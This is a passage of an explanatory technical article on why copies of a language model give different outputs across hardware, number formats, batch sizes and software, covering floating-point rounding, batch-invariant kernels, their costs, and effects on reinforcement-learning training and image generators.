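# Whether copies of an AI model behave the same on different hardware, number formats and software

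## What a copy of a model contains, and why machines compute it differently

A trained AI model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which describes how to combine them. Training sets the weights, which are then ordinary data that anyone with the file can copy exactly. But computers do not all carry out the model's calculations in the same way, because they differ in their chips, the formats in which they hold numbers, and the programs that drive the chips. Two perfect copies of a model can therefore give different answers to the same question, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. This matters to researchers who compare models, companies that run one model on several kinds of chip, and anyone who wants a model to stay the same for years.

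The underlying cause is rounding. Because of the way a language model produces text, a tiny rounding error can change a word in its output.

### From a prompt to a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. For a chat model, a prompt template first wraps the user's words in markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Nearly all the computation in both parts is matrix multiplication. Each number it produces is a long sum, often of thousands of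 terms, where each term is an input times a weight.

A last multiplication gives the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The sampler then picks one token. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, it always takes the highest-scoring one; at higher temperatures it draws at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes, and each pass has all the earlier choices as its input. One different token near the start changes the input of everything after it.

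The inference stack is everything apart from the model itself that produces the answer. The chip is at the bottom, along with the drivers through which other software uses it. Numerical libraries supply the kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. A serving program above them (vLLM is a common one) queues users' requests and decides which to process together. The tokenizer, the template and the sampler are also part of the stack, but differences in them cause a different kind of problem. A wrong template changes the model's input, whereas a different chip or library changes how the arithmetic is done on the same input.

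An engineer can check whether two files hold the same weights by comparing their cryptographic hashes, short strings that in practice change whenever any bit of the file does. Matching hashes show that the weights are the same, but they don't show what hardware and software will run them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists five things an outside checker must know to recompute a model's internal numbers exactly: the weights, the model of chip, how the operator divides the work among several chips, the versions of all the software, and the number of requests in each pass. The list omits the sampler's settings because it covers only the arithmetic.

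### Formats and rounding

Chips hold these numbers in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation in base two. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, part of the chip maker's programming guide, gives the layout: one bit for the sign, some bits for the exponent and the rest for the fraction, with the value

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 1.\text{fraction} \times 2^{\text{exponent} - \text{bias}}.$$

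The exponent sets how large or small a number can be. The fraction sets how finely the format divides that range, and this precision differs a great deal among the three common formats.

| Format | Total bits | Fraction bits | Gap between 1.0 and the next number | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

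BF16 keeps the range of FP32 in half the space, but it is less precise. The gaps between the values it can represent widen as the values get larger. Between 16 and 32, the gaps are sixteen times as wide as they are just above 1, so the BF16 values next to 20 are 19.875 and 20.125.

When a result falls between two numbers that the format can represent, the chip rounds it, normally to the nearer one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004 but which becomes 1.0 in both 16-bit formats.

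Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, using fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. A model with quantized weights is not an exact copy of the original, because quantization rounds most of the weights to the nearest value that the smaller format allows.

Rounding alone would do no harm to reproducibility if every machine rounded the same things. The trouble is that the result depends on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 to show it. In BF16 there is nothing between 1.0 and 1.0078, and the midpoint of that gap is about 1.0039. Take the two small numbers first. They make 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which lies above the midpoint, so the chip rounds it up:

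$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 \;\rightarrow\; 1.0078$$

Now start from 1.0. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, below the midpoint, and the chip rounds back to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, and the same thing happens again:

$$(1.0 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 \;\rightarrow\; 1.0$$

Either small number, added to 1.0 on its own, is lost to rounding. The exact answer is 1.0043, so both results are wrong by roughly the same amount, one too low and the other too high. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so moving the brackets can change the total.

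More precise formats reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. In FP16 the same three numbers add up to 1.0039 in one order and 1.0049 in the other. In FP32 both orders give the same sum, but when Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, even FP32 gives two results that differ in the last bit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, has a more extreme example. It takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffles them ten thousand times and adds them in 64-bit arithmetic after each shuffle. This produces 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

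The worked example is exaggerated in one respect. Kernels for 16-bit models usually keep the running total of a long sum in FP32 and round to BF16 only when they store the result, so a small term does not vanish at every step. But that final rounding can still enlarge a small difference. Suppose two orders of addition give FP32 totals of 1.0039061 and 1.0039064, which are two FP32 steps apart. They fall on opposite sides of the BF16 midpoint, so the chip stores one as 1.0 and the other as 1.0078. A BF16 step is 65,536 times as large as an FP32 step, so rounding has turned a difference in the seventh decimal place into one in the third. The next layer then computes from the rounded value.

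Most such differences don't change the generated text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) puts them at a few units in the last place (one unit is the gap between neighbouring numbers) and notes that greedy decoding normally hides them, because the highest logit remains the highest. They can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show the leading candidates where two greedy BF16 runs of the same model diverge. In one run, "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" has 43.91%, while in the other, "have" leads by 46.65% to 46.64%.

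Rounding error could explain even a difference of three percentage points. By the softmax formula, a ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two logits, which is the gap between adjacent BF16 values in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would account for the different word.

### Why the order changes

A graphics chip (GPU) would waste most of its hardware if it added a column of figures from top to bottom, as a person does. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 active cores and its H100 has 132, and a kernel is fast only if it keeps them busy. Thinking Machines describes a typical case in which a multiplication produces a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, and the kernel divides the grid among the cores in tiles of 128 by 128. That makes only 64 tiles, which would leave 68 of an H100's cores idle. To use more of them,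 the kernel splits each sum in half, gives the halves to different cores and adds the two partial totals at the end, a technique called split-K. This regrouping makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change a floating-point result because each addition is rounded.

Reduction order is the order in which a kernel adds up a long sum, and several factors affect it. One is the shape of the input, which determines the number of tiles. A long prompt produces a tall matrix with work for every core, while generating one more token produces a matrix with very few rows. *LLM-42* (2026) describes kernels that change how they split sums according to the size of the input, so the same logical operation adds its terms in different orders at different times, depending partly on how many other requests share the pass.

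The library matters because it chooses the algorithm. According to NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library*, the manual for the company's matrix software, built-in rules may select a split algorithm, especially when the sums are long compared with the output. NVIDIA guarantees the same bits on every run only for the same software version on chips with the same architecture and number of cores, with exceptions for some ways of running several tasks at once. The effect of a new version is hard to predict. Cankaya compared versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, on A100 chips. Going from 12.8 to 12.9 changed none of the sampled bits, but between 11.8 and 12.1 the internal vectors of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model changed by 1 to 5%. This is far more than a single rounding would cause, because the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

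The chip also affects the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) attributes the different outputs of different GPUs to software that selects a different kernel for each architecture, and to the chips' matrix units, which add in patterns that their makers do not fully specify. Results can also vary on ordinary processors. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns of this for Intel's mathematical library, which has special modes that restore identical bits under certain conditions. On the small ARM processors of phones and other devices, the hardware and the software's choice of kernel jointly determine the order of addition, as *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out, so the model's developers do not control it.

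All this can happen even on machines that fully comply with IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all mainstream computers have followed since 1985. The standard specifies the result of each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to the last bit, but programmers can arrange those operations as they like. In an example from an NVIDIA white paper, two programs multiply two vectors of four numbers pair by pair. One adds the products from left to right, while the other adds the first two and the last two, then adds those two sums. Each program gives the same answer on every compliant machine, but the two programs' answers may differ.

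The white paper also compares the results of running the same code on two chips from 2011. The code squares a number and subtracts another number very close to the square. The Intel-type processor rounded the square before subtracting and got exactly zero. The GPU used an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end, and got the true value, 2⁻⁴⁶. Both results comply with the standard.

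The standard does not guarantee the last bit of exponentials, sines and cosines. To round an exponential correctly, a program must determine whether the true value lies above or below the midpoint between two adjacent representable numbers. For rare inputs, the value is so close to the midpoint that this takes inconveniently many extra digits. Most mathematical libraries therefore don't guarantee correct rounding and instead specify a small maximum error. NVIDIA's 64-bit sine, for instance, stays within two units in the last place. Two libraries can both stay within their specified error and still return different results for the same input.

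Language models use these functions constantly. They compute exponentials in softmax and inside attention, and many use sines and cosines to mark the position of each token. Cankaya found that the results of NVIDIA's fast circuits for exponentials and reciprocal square roots differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units, and in the same way every time. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the documentation for PyTorch, the most common software framework for neural networks, states that a processor and a GPU can return different results even for bitwise-identical inputs.

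### Repeatable is not the same as unchanging

People often describe these differences as randomness in the hardware, and one mechanism fits that description. A kernel can use atomic addition, in which each core adds its partial total to a shared sum as soon as it finishes. The order in which the cores finish depends on memory traffic, temperature and other chance factors, so two runs of the same kernel on the same data can give different bits. Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order of addition to this kind of thread scheduling.

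Thinking Machines quoted one of their passages and argued that its explanation misses the main cause. It multiplied the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times, and the results were identical in every bit. Modern kernels for running language models seldom use atomic additions. They combine partial sums in a fixed order, regardless of which core finishes first.

Cankaya's measurements support this. Repeated runs of models from several families gave identical bits, even on different physical cards, when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of the work and the number of requests stayed the same. The exception was a kernel for certain integer-quantized models, and its source code did contain atomic additions. This is strong evidence for the widely used combination tested, but the tests covered only NVIDIA chips and two serving programs, so they don't rule out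 differences between runs on other setups.

A computation is deterministic if repeating it under the same conditions gives identical bits. It is invariant to a condition if the bits stay the same when that condition changes. A kernel can be invariant to the number of requests in a batch (batch invariance) and still give different results on another chip. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists all four of PyTorch's attention implementations as deterministic when a model is producing text, but warns that their outputs differ from one another because each adds in its own order. Cankaya calls ordinary inference software "deterministic but non-invariant".

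A complete record of the conditions is enough to reproduce an old result if the computation is deterministic, but not if the bits vary from run to run. In practice, the conditions keep changing or nobody wrote them down. PyTorch and other frameworks offer a setting that forces deterministic algorithms, which stops the variation between runs but doesn't help when conditions change or go unrecorded. One of NVIDIA's basic libraries now lets programmers choose among three levels of reproducibility for a sum: no guarantee, the same bits on the same GPU, or the same bits on different GPUs. The strictest level takes 20 to 30% longer on large sums, and so far the choice exists only for sums and similar reductions.

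### How alike two copies need to be

"The same behaviour" can mean at least three things. Two copies are bit-identical if their internal numbers agree in every bit. They are token-identical if they produce the same text. They are behaviourally equivalent if they show each kind of behaviour (correct answers, refusals, errors) at the same rate, within a margin stated in advance.

Bit-identical copies with the same sampler settings and random seed are also token-identical, but token-identical copies need not be bit-identical. *Reproducible by Seed?*, a study of image generators, cites earlier work by the same group in which token probabilities differed between runs although the text did not. Such agreement lasts only until a prompt leads to a near tie between tokens.

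Behavioural equivalence allows individual answers to change. Suppose two copies answer the same hundred questions, and each gets five right that the other gets wrong. The churn, the share of prompts whose outcome changed, is 10%, and the shift, the change in the overall rate, is zero.

Bit-identity is most useful to an auditor who must verify that a company ran the model it claims to have run. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a method for such checks, describes the easy case, in which the model, software and device are all fixed and the auditor reruns the computation once and checks for exact equality. Real providers mix chips and write their own kernels, so the auditor has to accept approximate matches. Cankaya objects that a dishonest operator can use that tolerance to hide things such as secret messages in the choice of words or unreported computation. Whether an auditor needs to worry about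 this depends on how much the parties distrust each other, and Cankaya has rival states in mind.

Token-identity is enough to exactly reproduce a score on a benchmark, a standard test researchers use to compare models. Behavioural equivalence is enough if the score comes with accurate error bars. Along the same lines, Yuan and colleagues advise researchers who report a single greedy run to compute in FP32, so that others get the same text, and those who can run many random samples to report the average and its spread.

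Most users need only behavioural equivalence. Someone who asks a question once loses nothing if another chip would have given a different answer, as long as that answer was no better.

An institution that has tested a model and built a procedure around it, such as a hospital, is in a harder position because it needs the error rates it measured to hold after the next change of hardware. This requires behavioural equivalence over years. If it must also explain why the model gave a particular answer on a particular day, it needs token-identity for that case, and therefore a record of the whole stack. The stated margin deserves suspicion here as well, because a fault that occurs once in ten thousand prompts will probably not show up in a test of a thousand. Two copies can both pass that test even if only one has the fault.

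## One prompt sent a thousand times to the same model

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. They had the model write 1,000 tokens each time and used greedy decoding, so the sampler added no randomness. They published the result on 10 September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the company's research blog.

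All thousand answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The eight answers can account for at most eight of the eighty different texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72. A long answer has many points where the top tokens are almost equally likely, and answers can diverge at any of them.

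### Threads that finish in random order

The usual explanation was that cores finish in an unpredictable order. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, said after reading Thinking Machines' article that he had believed it too.

That explanation requires atomic additions. The forward pass, the computation from input tokens to logits, normally contains none, because programmers can avoid them in two ways with little loss of speed. Suppose a kernel has 100 cores and must add up lists of 100 numbers. If there are 500 lists, each core can add up whole lists by itself. If there are only a few, the kernel can split each list into five parts of 20 and add the five partial totals in a set order. In training, a common way of computing attention's gradients does use atomic additions.

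In a second run, the team replaced the standard kernels with ones that always add in the same order, and all thousand answers were identical. This result alone doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the new kernels would also have removed any atomic additions. The evidence against the thread explanation comes from the code of the standard kernels and from the repeated multiplications that gave the same bits every time.

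### From server load to a different word

The thousand requests differed in which other requests the server processed with them. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory on every pass, and one reading can serve many requests, so servers process requests in batches. New requests join and finished ones leave between passes, so a request may share one pass with three others and a later pass with thirty. While the model is generating text, each request contributes one row to the matrix that enters a layer, so the load on the server determines how many rows the matrix has.

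The software then chooses a kernel, or a kernel's settings, to suit that number of rows. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, print part of an attention kernel that shows how this works. When the requests are long, the kernel's target is 528 pieces of work, four for each of an H100's 132 cores. It counts eight pieces per request, divides 528 by the total and rounds up to get the number of parts into which it splits each request's sum.

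With eight requests in the batch, the calculation is 528 / 64, which rounds up to nine parts. With 32 requests, it is 528 / 256, which rounds up to three. If a request's earlier text fills 90 pages of memory, the kernel adds it up as nine groups of ten pages in the smaller batch and three groups of thirty in the larger one. The same request can therefore end up with different bits. An AI agent wrote this kernel. Bao and colleagues looked at 131 published kernels written by agents, found 83 to which the question applies, and confirmed that the results of 19 of those depend on the batch.

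Ordinary library code behaves the same way. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a large matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The difference is larger than normal because the products being added are as large as a million and mostly cancel out. But each calculation gave the same result every time it was repeated.

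The server is therefore deterministic but not batch-invariant. A user controls only one of the requests in a batch and can't predict the others, so the output can seem to vary at random. This applies equally to models running on GPUs, ordinary processors or TPUs, Google's AI chips.

*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how load affects benchmark results. It ran the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K on the serving program SGLang at three levels of load, with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, a churn of 2.5%. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Yet Qwen's accuracy only moved between 93.71% and 94.01%, a largest shift of 0.3 percentage points. A researcher who only wants the model's average score can ignore this variation, but one who claims that a change to the model fixed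 twenty particular problems has to account for it.

### Kernels that always add in the same order

Most operations in a language model treat every number separately and are batch-invariant already. Three involve long sums: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard typical size. For a vector $x$ of length $d$ and learned weights $w$, it computes

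$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2}}.$$

The order of addition matters in the sum of squares. The simplest design gives each row to one core, which adds up the whole row. A larger batch gives each core more rows, but the order within a row stays the same. When a small batch has fewer rows than cores, splitting each row among several cores would be faster, but it would change the order of addition. The batch-invariant version leaves the extra cores idle instead. This slows the computation little, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

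In matrix multiplication, the software may again split the sums when batches are small. It also uses different instructions on the tensor cores, the units of an NVIDIA chip that multiply small matrices. An instruction designed for a tile 256 rows high wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so a library switches to a smaller one, which may add numbers in a different order. To avoid both changes, Thinking Machines compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size.

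Attention is harder because its sums run over the text itself. To process a token, the model compares it with every earlier token and takes a weighted sum of vectors, one per earlier token. The server stores those vectors in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. How much of a text is already in the cache depends on how the server divided up the work. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrived together, it would need only four. This changes how the terms of the sum are grouped, which can change the result. Thinking Machines therefore writes the new vectors into the cache first and then treats everything as one sequence.

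The remaining issue is how the attention kernel splits up the text. When a model generates one token at a time, there is very little to divide among the chip's cores except the length of the text, and a long text has to be divided to keep the cores from sitting idle. Standard kernels set the number of parts according to how busy the chip is and then divide the text evenly, for example 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. Thinking Machines fixed the size of a part instead. With a size of 256, a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, whatever else is in the batch.

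### What it costs

Published estimates of the slowdown range from 20% to tenfold, largely because they measure different things. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) timed SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses the new kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) compared vLLM's similar batch-invariant mode with its ordinary one. Xin and colleagues tested both programs under heavier, more realistic traffic.

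| Source | What ran | Measure | Cost of batch invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | One matrix-multiplication kernel, against NVIDIA's library | Speed of that kernel | About 20% slower |
| Thinking Machines | vLLM, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | Total time | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, 256 requests | Total time | 24 to 46% more, 34% on average, with its two faster attention libraries |
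| *BlockLock* | vLLM, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Latency | More than doubled |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, models of 30 and 70 billion weights on four GPUs | Latency per token under load | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, same models | Latency per token under load | 2.83 to 10.3 times |

The often-repeated figure of 61.5% comes from the second row, since 42 seconds is 61.5% longer than 26. LMSYS cites it as the slowdown that Thinking Machines reported. A server that takes 42 seconds to do 26 seconds' work has lost 38% of its throughput, not 61.5%. By the same conversion, LMSYS's own average of 34% more time is a loss of about 26%. Thinking Machines' first attempt took 55 seconds, before the team improved its attention kernel, and the team described even the later version as barely optimised.

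The largest slowdowns may include time that requests spent waiting in a queue. If requests arrive as fast as the ordinary server can handle them, a slower server falls behind, and the waiting time counts towards the latency. When Xin and colleagues looked at single generation steps, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.36 to 2 times as long as the ordinary one, which is closer to the slowdown from the arithmetic alone. An operator who buys enough machines to keep the queue short would see a slowdown of about that size, while one who switches the mode on without adding machines could see the much larger figures.

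### Cheaper routes to the same bits

Because the differences arise when the batch size changes, one alternative is to keep it fixed. At a fixed batch size, most matrix kernels give a request the same bits regardless of its position in the batch or what the other requests contain. *CoRun* (2026) therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy rows during generation so that the kernels always receive the same shape. It still has to turn off attention splitting. *BlockLock* also fixes the shape and reports 5.4 to 6.9% more latency than ordinary vLLM in batches of four.

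*LLM-42* keeps the fast kernels and changing batches, and checks the results afterwards. The server generates tokens as usual, then runs a short stretch of them through the model again in a pass of fixed shape, which always adds in the same order. The server keeps the tokens that match, discards everything from the first mismatch onward, and continues from the token chosen by the second pass. Rounding seldom changes the chosen token, so the server seldom has to discard any.

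Checking a longer stretch of tokens at once uses the chip more efficiently, but a mismatch near the beginning then wastes more work. *LLM-42* checks short stretches from several requests together, which limits the wasted work while still using the chip efficiently. Its main advantage is that a server can check only the requests that need reproducible answers. The overhead grows with those requests' share of the traffic, whereas SGLang's deterministic mode slows every request, with an overhead that *LLM-42* reports as up to 56%.

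Xin and colleagues took a third approach in Detent (November 2026). They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. The batch affects the results only through the code that chooses the kernel and its settings. Their software analyses that code as a graph of the calculations leading from the batch's properties to the final choice, and looks for the smallest set of values that cuts every path between the two. On Qwen3-30B, nine values were enough: three for attention, three for the exchange of partial sums between GPUs, and three for the model's experts, the blocks of weights it chooses among for each token. Detent replaces these values with the constants that run fastest on a sample of the expected traffic.

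The resulting system takes 4 to 17 percent longer per token than an ordinary server, but that speed depends on forecasting the traffic well. When Xin and colleagues processed long documents with settings tuned for short chats, one test took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings. An operator can retune the system, but new settings can change the order in which numbers are added, so the new answers may not match the old ones.

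Xin and colleagues also rebuilt *LLM-42* on their version of SGLang and compared it with Detent on live traffic. *LLM-42* had 15 to 20% higher median latency when only 2% of requests needed reproducible answers, and took four to five times as long when all of them did. But in bulk processing of long documents, *LLM-42* was up to 2.6% faster when at most a fifth of the requests needed checking. These results come from a competitor, and the paper discloses that the rebuilt version failed, by 44%, one of the checks the team had registered in advance to show that it matched the original. The team traced this to a faster SGLang baseline and changed the check after seeing the data. The two versions were within 2% of each other on the revised check.

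The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into its own production kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, describes two attention kernels that add in exactly the same order. One processes each text on a single core, which works well when there are enough texts to keep all the cores busy. The other spreads a text over several cores, and the software uses it for the last, partly filled round of work, when many cores would otherwise be idle. Writing two matching kernels takes more work than using one for everything, but it recovers much of the lost speed. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own and in most cases stopped splitting sums. The report calls the remaining overhead when generating text "negligible" but gives no figure, so it is hard to compare with the other results.

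### Modes that are not always deterministic

A serving program with a deterministic mode still needs a definition of what that mode guarantees. Besides varying the batch, a server may process a long prompt in chunks of different sizes, reuse part of an earlier conversation from its cache, or discard that part when memory runs short and compute it again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers all of these cases. It compares two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state, on servers with the same model, hardware and software. The system is deterministic if both requests produce the same tokens and bit-identical logits at every position they have both reached, regardless of how the server scheduled the work.

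Qin and colleagues then tested the existing modes against it. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode also passed them all with one attention library. With another, it passed only 3 of the 384 comparisons between text that the model had generated token by token and the same text processed in one go.

On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, every deterministic configuration failed some comparisons of every kind. With one attention library, outputs from vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 between chunk sizes. Part of the cause was that some of Gemma's layers, unlike the Llama model's, process only a limited window of recent text. The attention library checks the longest text in the batch to decide whether to enforce that window, so one long request could change the kernel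 used for the others.

These findings are compatible with those of Xin and colleagues, who found that both programs' modes were batch-invariant on the two larger models they used. Batch invariance depends on the model, the attention library and the serving program, so a team that relies on one of these modes should test its own combination. Qin and colleagues don't regard all the mismatches as bugs, because the developers had promised only batch invariance.

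Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof. It shows that the scheduler and the cache always give the kernels the right inputs, and that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request. The proof for the engine is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 for the program itself, and it assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones, and so far it runs only on a single GPU. Determinism also does not imply correctness, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a server that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition.

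### Why laboratories want it for training

Reproducible answers help with debugging and evaluation, but much of the work on them has come from people who train models by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and a program called the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Laboratories usually generate the answers with different software, a fast serving program called the sampler. The trainer then runs the same tokens through the same weights to calculate how probable each one was and how to change that probability.

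The standard method assumes on-policy training, meaning that the answers came from the same model that the trainer is adjusting. This is not quite true if the sampler and the trainer round differently. The sampler may have chosen a token with a probability of 0.50 when the trainer computes 0.49. These discrepancies multiply over an answer. If the trainer gave each of a thousand tokens a probability 0.1% lower than the sampler did, its probability for the whole answer would be 63% lower.

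One remedy is to weight each token by the ratio of the two probabilities,

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(a_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and each $\pi$ gives its probability after the preceding text. Tokens that the sampler picked too often then count for less. Batch invariance allows a more direct remedy. Once the sampler's results no longer depend on the batch, a laboratory can give the trainer the same kernels and make every ratio exactly 1.

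Thinking Machines tried three versions of the same training run on mathematics problems. With no remedy, the reward collapsed partway through, and the gap between the two sets of probabilities jumped at about the same time. With identical bits, the gap stayed at zero and training went smoothly. Training also went smoothly with the weighting, although a small gap remained, so on this evidence exact agreement wasn't necessary.

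Xin and colleagues found a similar collapse with a model of 1.5 billion weights, using a training recipe that other researchers had already seen fail in BF16. The ordinary setup's reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent in both halves, the reward reached 0.843 by step 600, but each token took 18% longer. Because the recipe was chosen for its known failure, these results show that the mismatch can ruin a run but give little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

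Using batch-invariant kernels in both the inference engine and the trainer does not make their results fully match if the kernels differ. When Xin and colleagues paired SGLang's deterministic mode with a trainer that used different batch-invariant kernels, between 9.9% and 63.9% of tokens matched bit for bit, depending on the step. All tokens matched at every step only when both ran the same kernels with the same settings.

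Training also needs random sampling, because a model that always gives the same answer has nothing to compare it with. LMSYS made the randomness repeatable by computing it from a seed. For each possible token $i$, the sampler derives a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 from the seed and picks the token with the highest value of

$$\frac{z_i}{T} - \ln(-\ln u_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit and $T$ the temperature. The random term has a particular distribution, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, that makes each token win exactly as often as its softmax probability requires. With this sampler and a deterministic trainer, LMSYS ran the same training twice on Qwen3-8B and got identical curves. The method was more fragile than that result suggests. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the seeded answers changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a common setting that excludes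 unlikely tokens.

DeepSeek wanted results to match across all stages of training and in the finished service. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes removing atomic additions from the gradient calculations, where they do make results vary from run to run. Each core now writes to its own buffer, and a final step adds up the buffers in a fixed order. If training suddenly goes wrong, engineers can repeat it exactly and look for the cause.

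### The same prompt and seed, a different picture

Image generators can give different pictures for the same prompt and seed, although users often assume they won't. *Reproducible by Seed?* tested six models by generating each picture alone and then in a batch. Exact repeats of a run always gave identical pixels, but for five of the six models, every picture changed when it was generated in a batch. This is a cleaner test than the Feynman experiment because one comparison keeps the batch fixed and the other changes it.

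A further test with Janus-Pro, one of the six models, narrowed the cause to batch size. The researchers ran four prompts in batches of eight, varying the other prompts in the batch (two sets) and the prompt's position (three positions). For each prompt, all six pictures were identical, but they differed from the one the model made when the prompt ran alone.

The size of the change depended on the kind of model. The study scored similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. FLUX 3 Klein is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually refines the whole picture. It scored 0.999 in BF16, a difference too small to see. Janus-Pro and Emu3.5, which produce a picture token by token, as a language model writes text, scored about 0.4 and 0.6 over a hundred prompts. Their scores were probably lower because, as with text, one changed token alters the input to all the later ones.

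HiDream-O1, another diffusion model, was the exception, because its pictures stayed identical in every bit in BF16 and in an 8-bit integer format. In FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, all of them changed, and the similarity fell to about 0.69. Most of the changed pictures in the study were as good as the originals, but some were worse. For example, Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard with the right digits when it made the picture alone, but with garbled digits when it made the picture in a batch. Someone who compares two image models at different batch sizes could mistake an effect like this for a difference in quality between the models.

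### One chip and one set of software

Batch invariance removes only the effect of other people's requests. Bao and colleagues define it for a single hardware and software environment. Qin and colleagues state that their proof does not extend to other number formats, compiler versions or chips, and Xin and colleagues promise identical bits only within one deployment with one set of constants. The number of chips also matters. When LMSYS released SGLang's deterministic mode, it gave consistent results on one or two GPUs, but larger groups needed further changes because the GPUs also have to add up their partial results in some order.

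Using a different chip can also change the order of addition. For Janus-Pro, switching GPU types changed every picture, by about as much as batching did. Xin and colleagues got Detent to work on NVIDIA's H100 and, after analysing and tuning it for the chip, on the newer B200. On each chip, a request then produced the same bits at any load, but the method doesn't ensure that the two chips' bits match.

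## The same models on twelve hardware configurations

Yuan and colleagues ran four open models of 7 or 8 billion weights on twelve configurations, which combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs sharing the model, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. They tested every configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32, always using vLLM to serve the models. In the main experiment they used greedy decoding, so every configuration would have produced the same text in exact arithmetic.

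Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more directly and had a limit of 2,048. All four worked through AIME'24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three sets of programming problems. The AIME'24 scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most:

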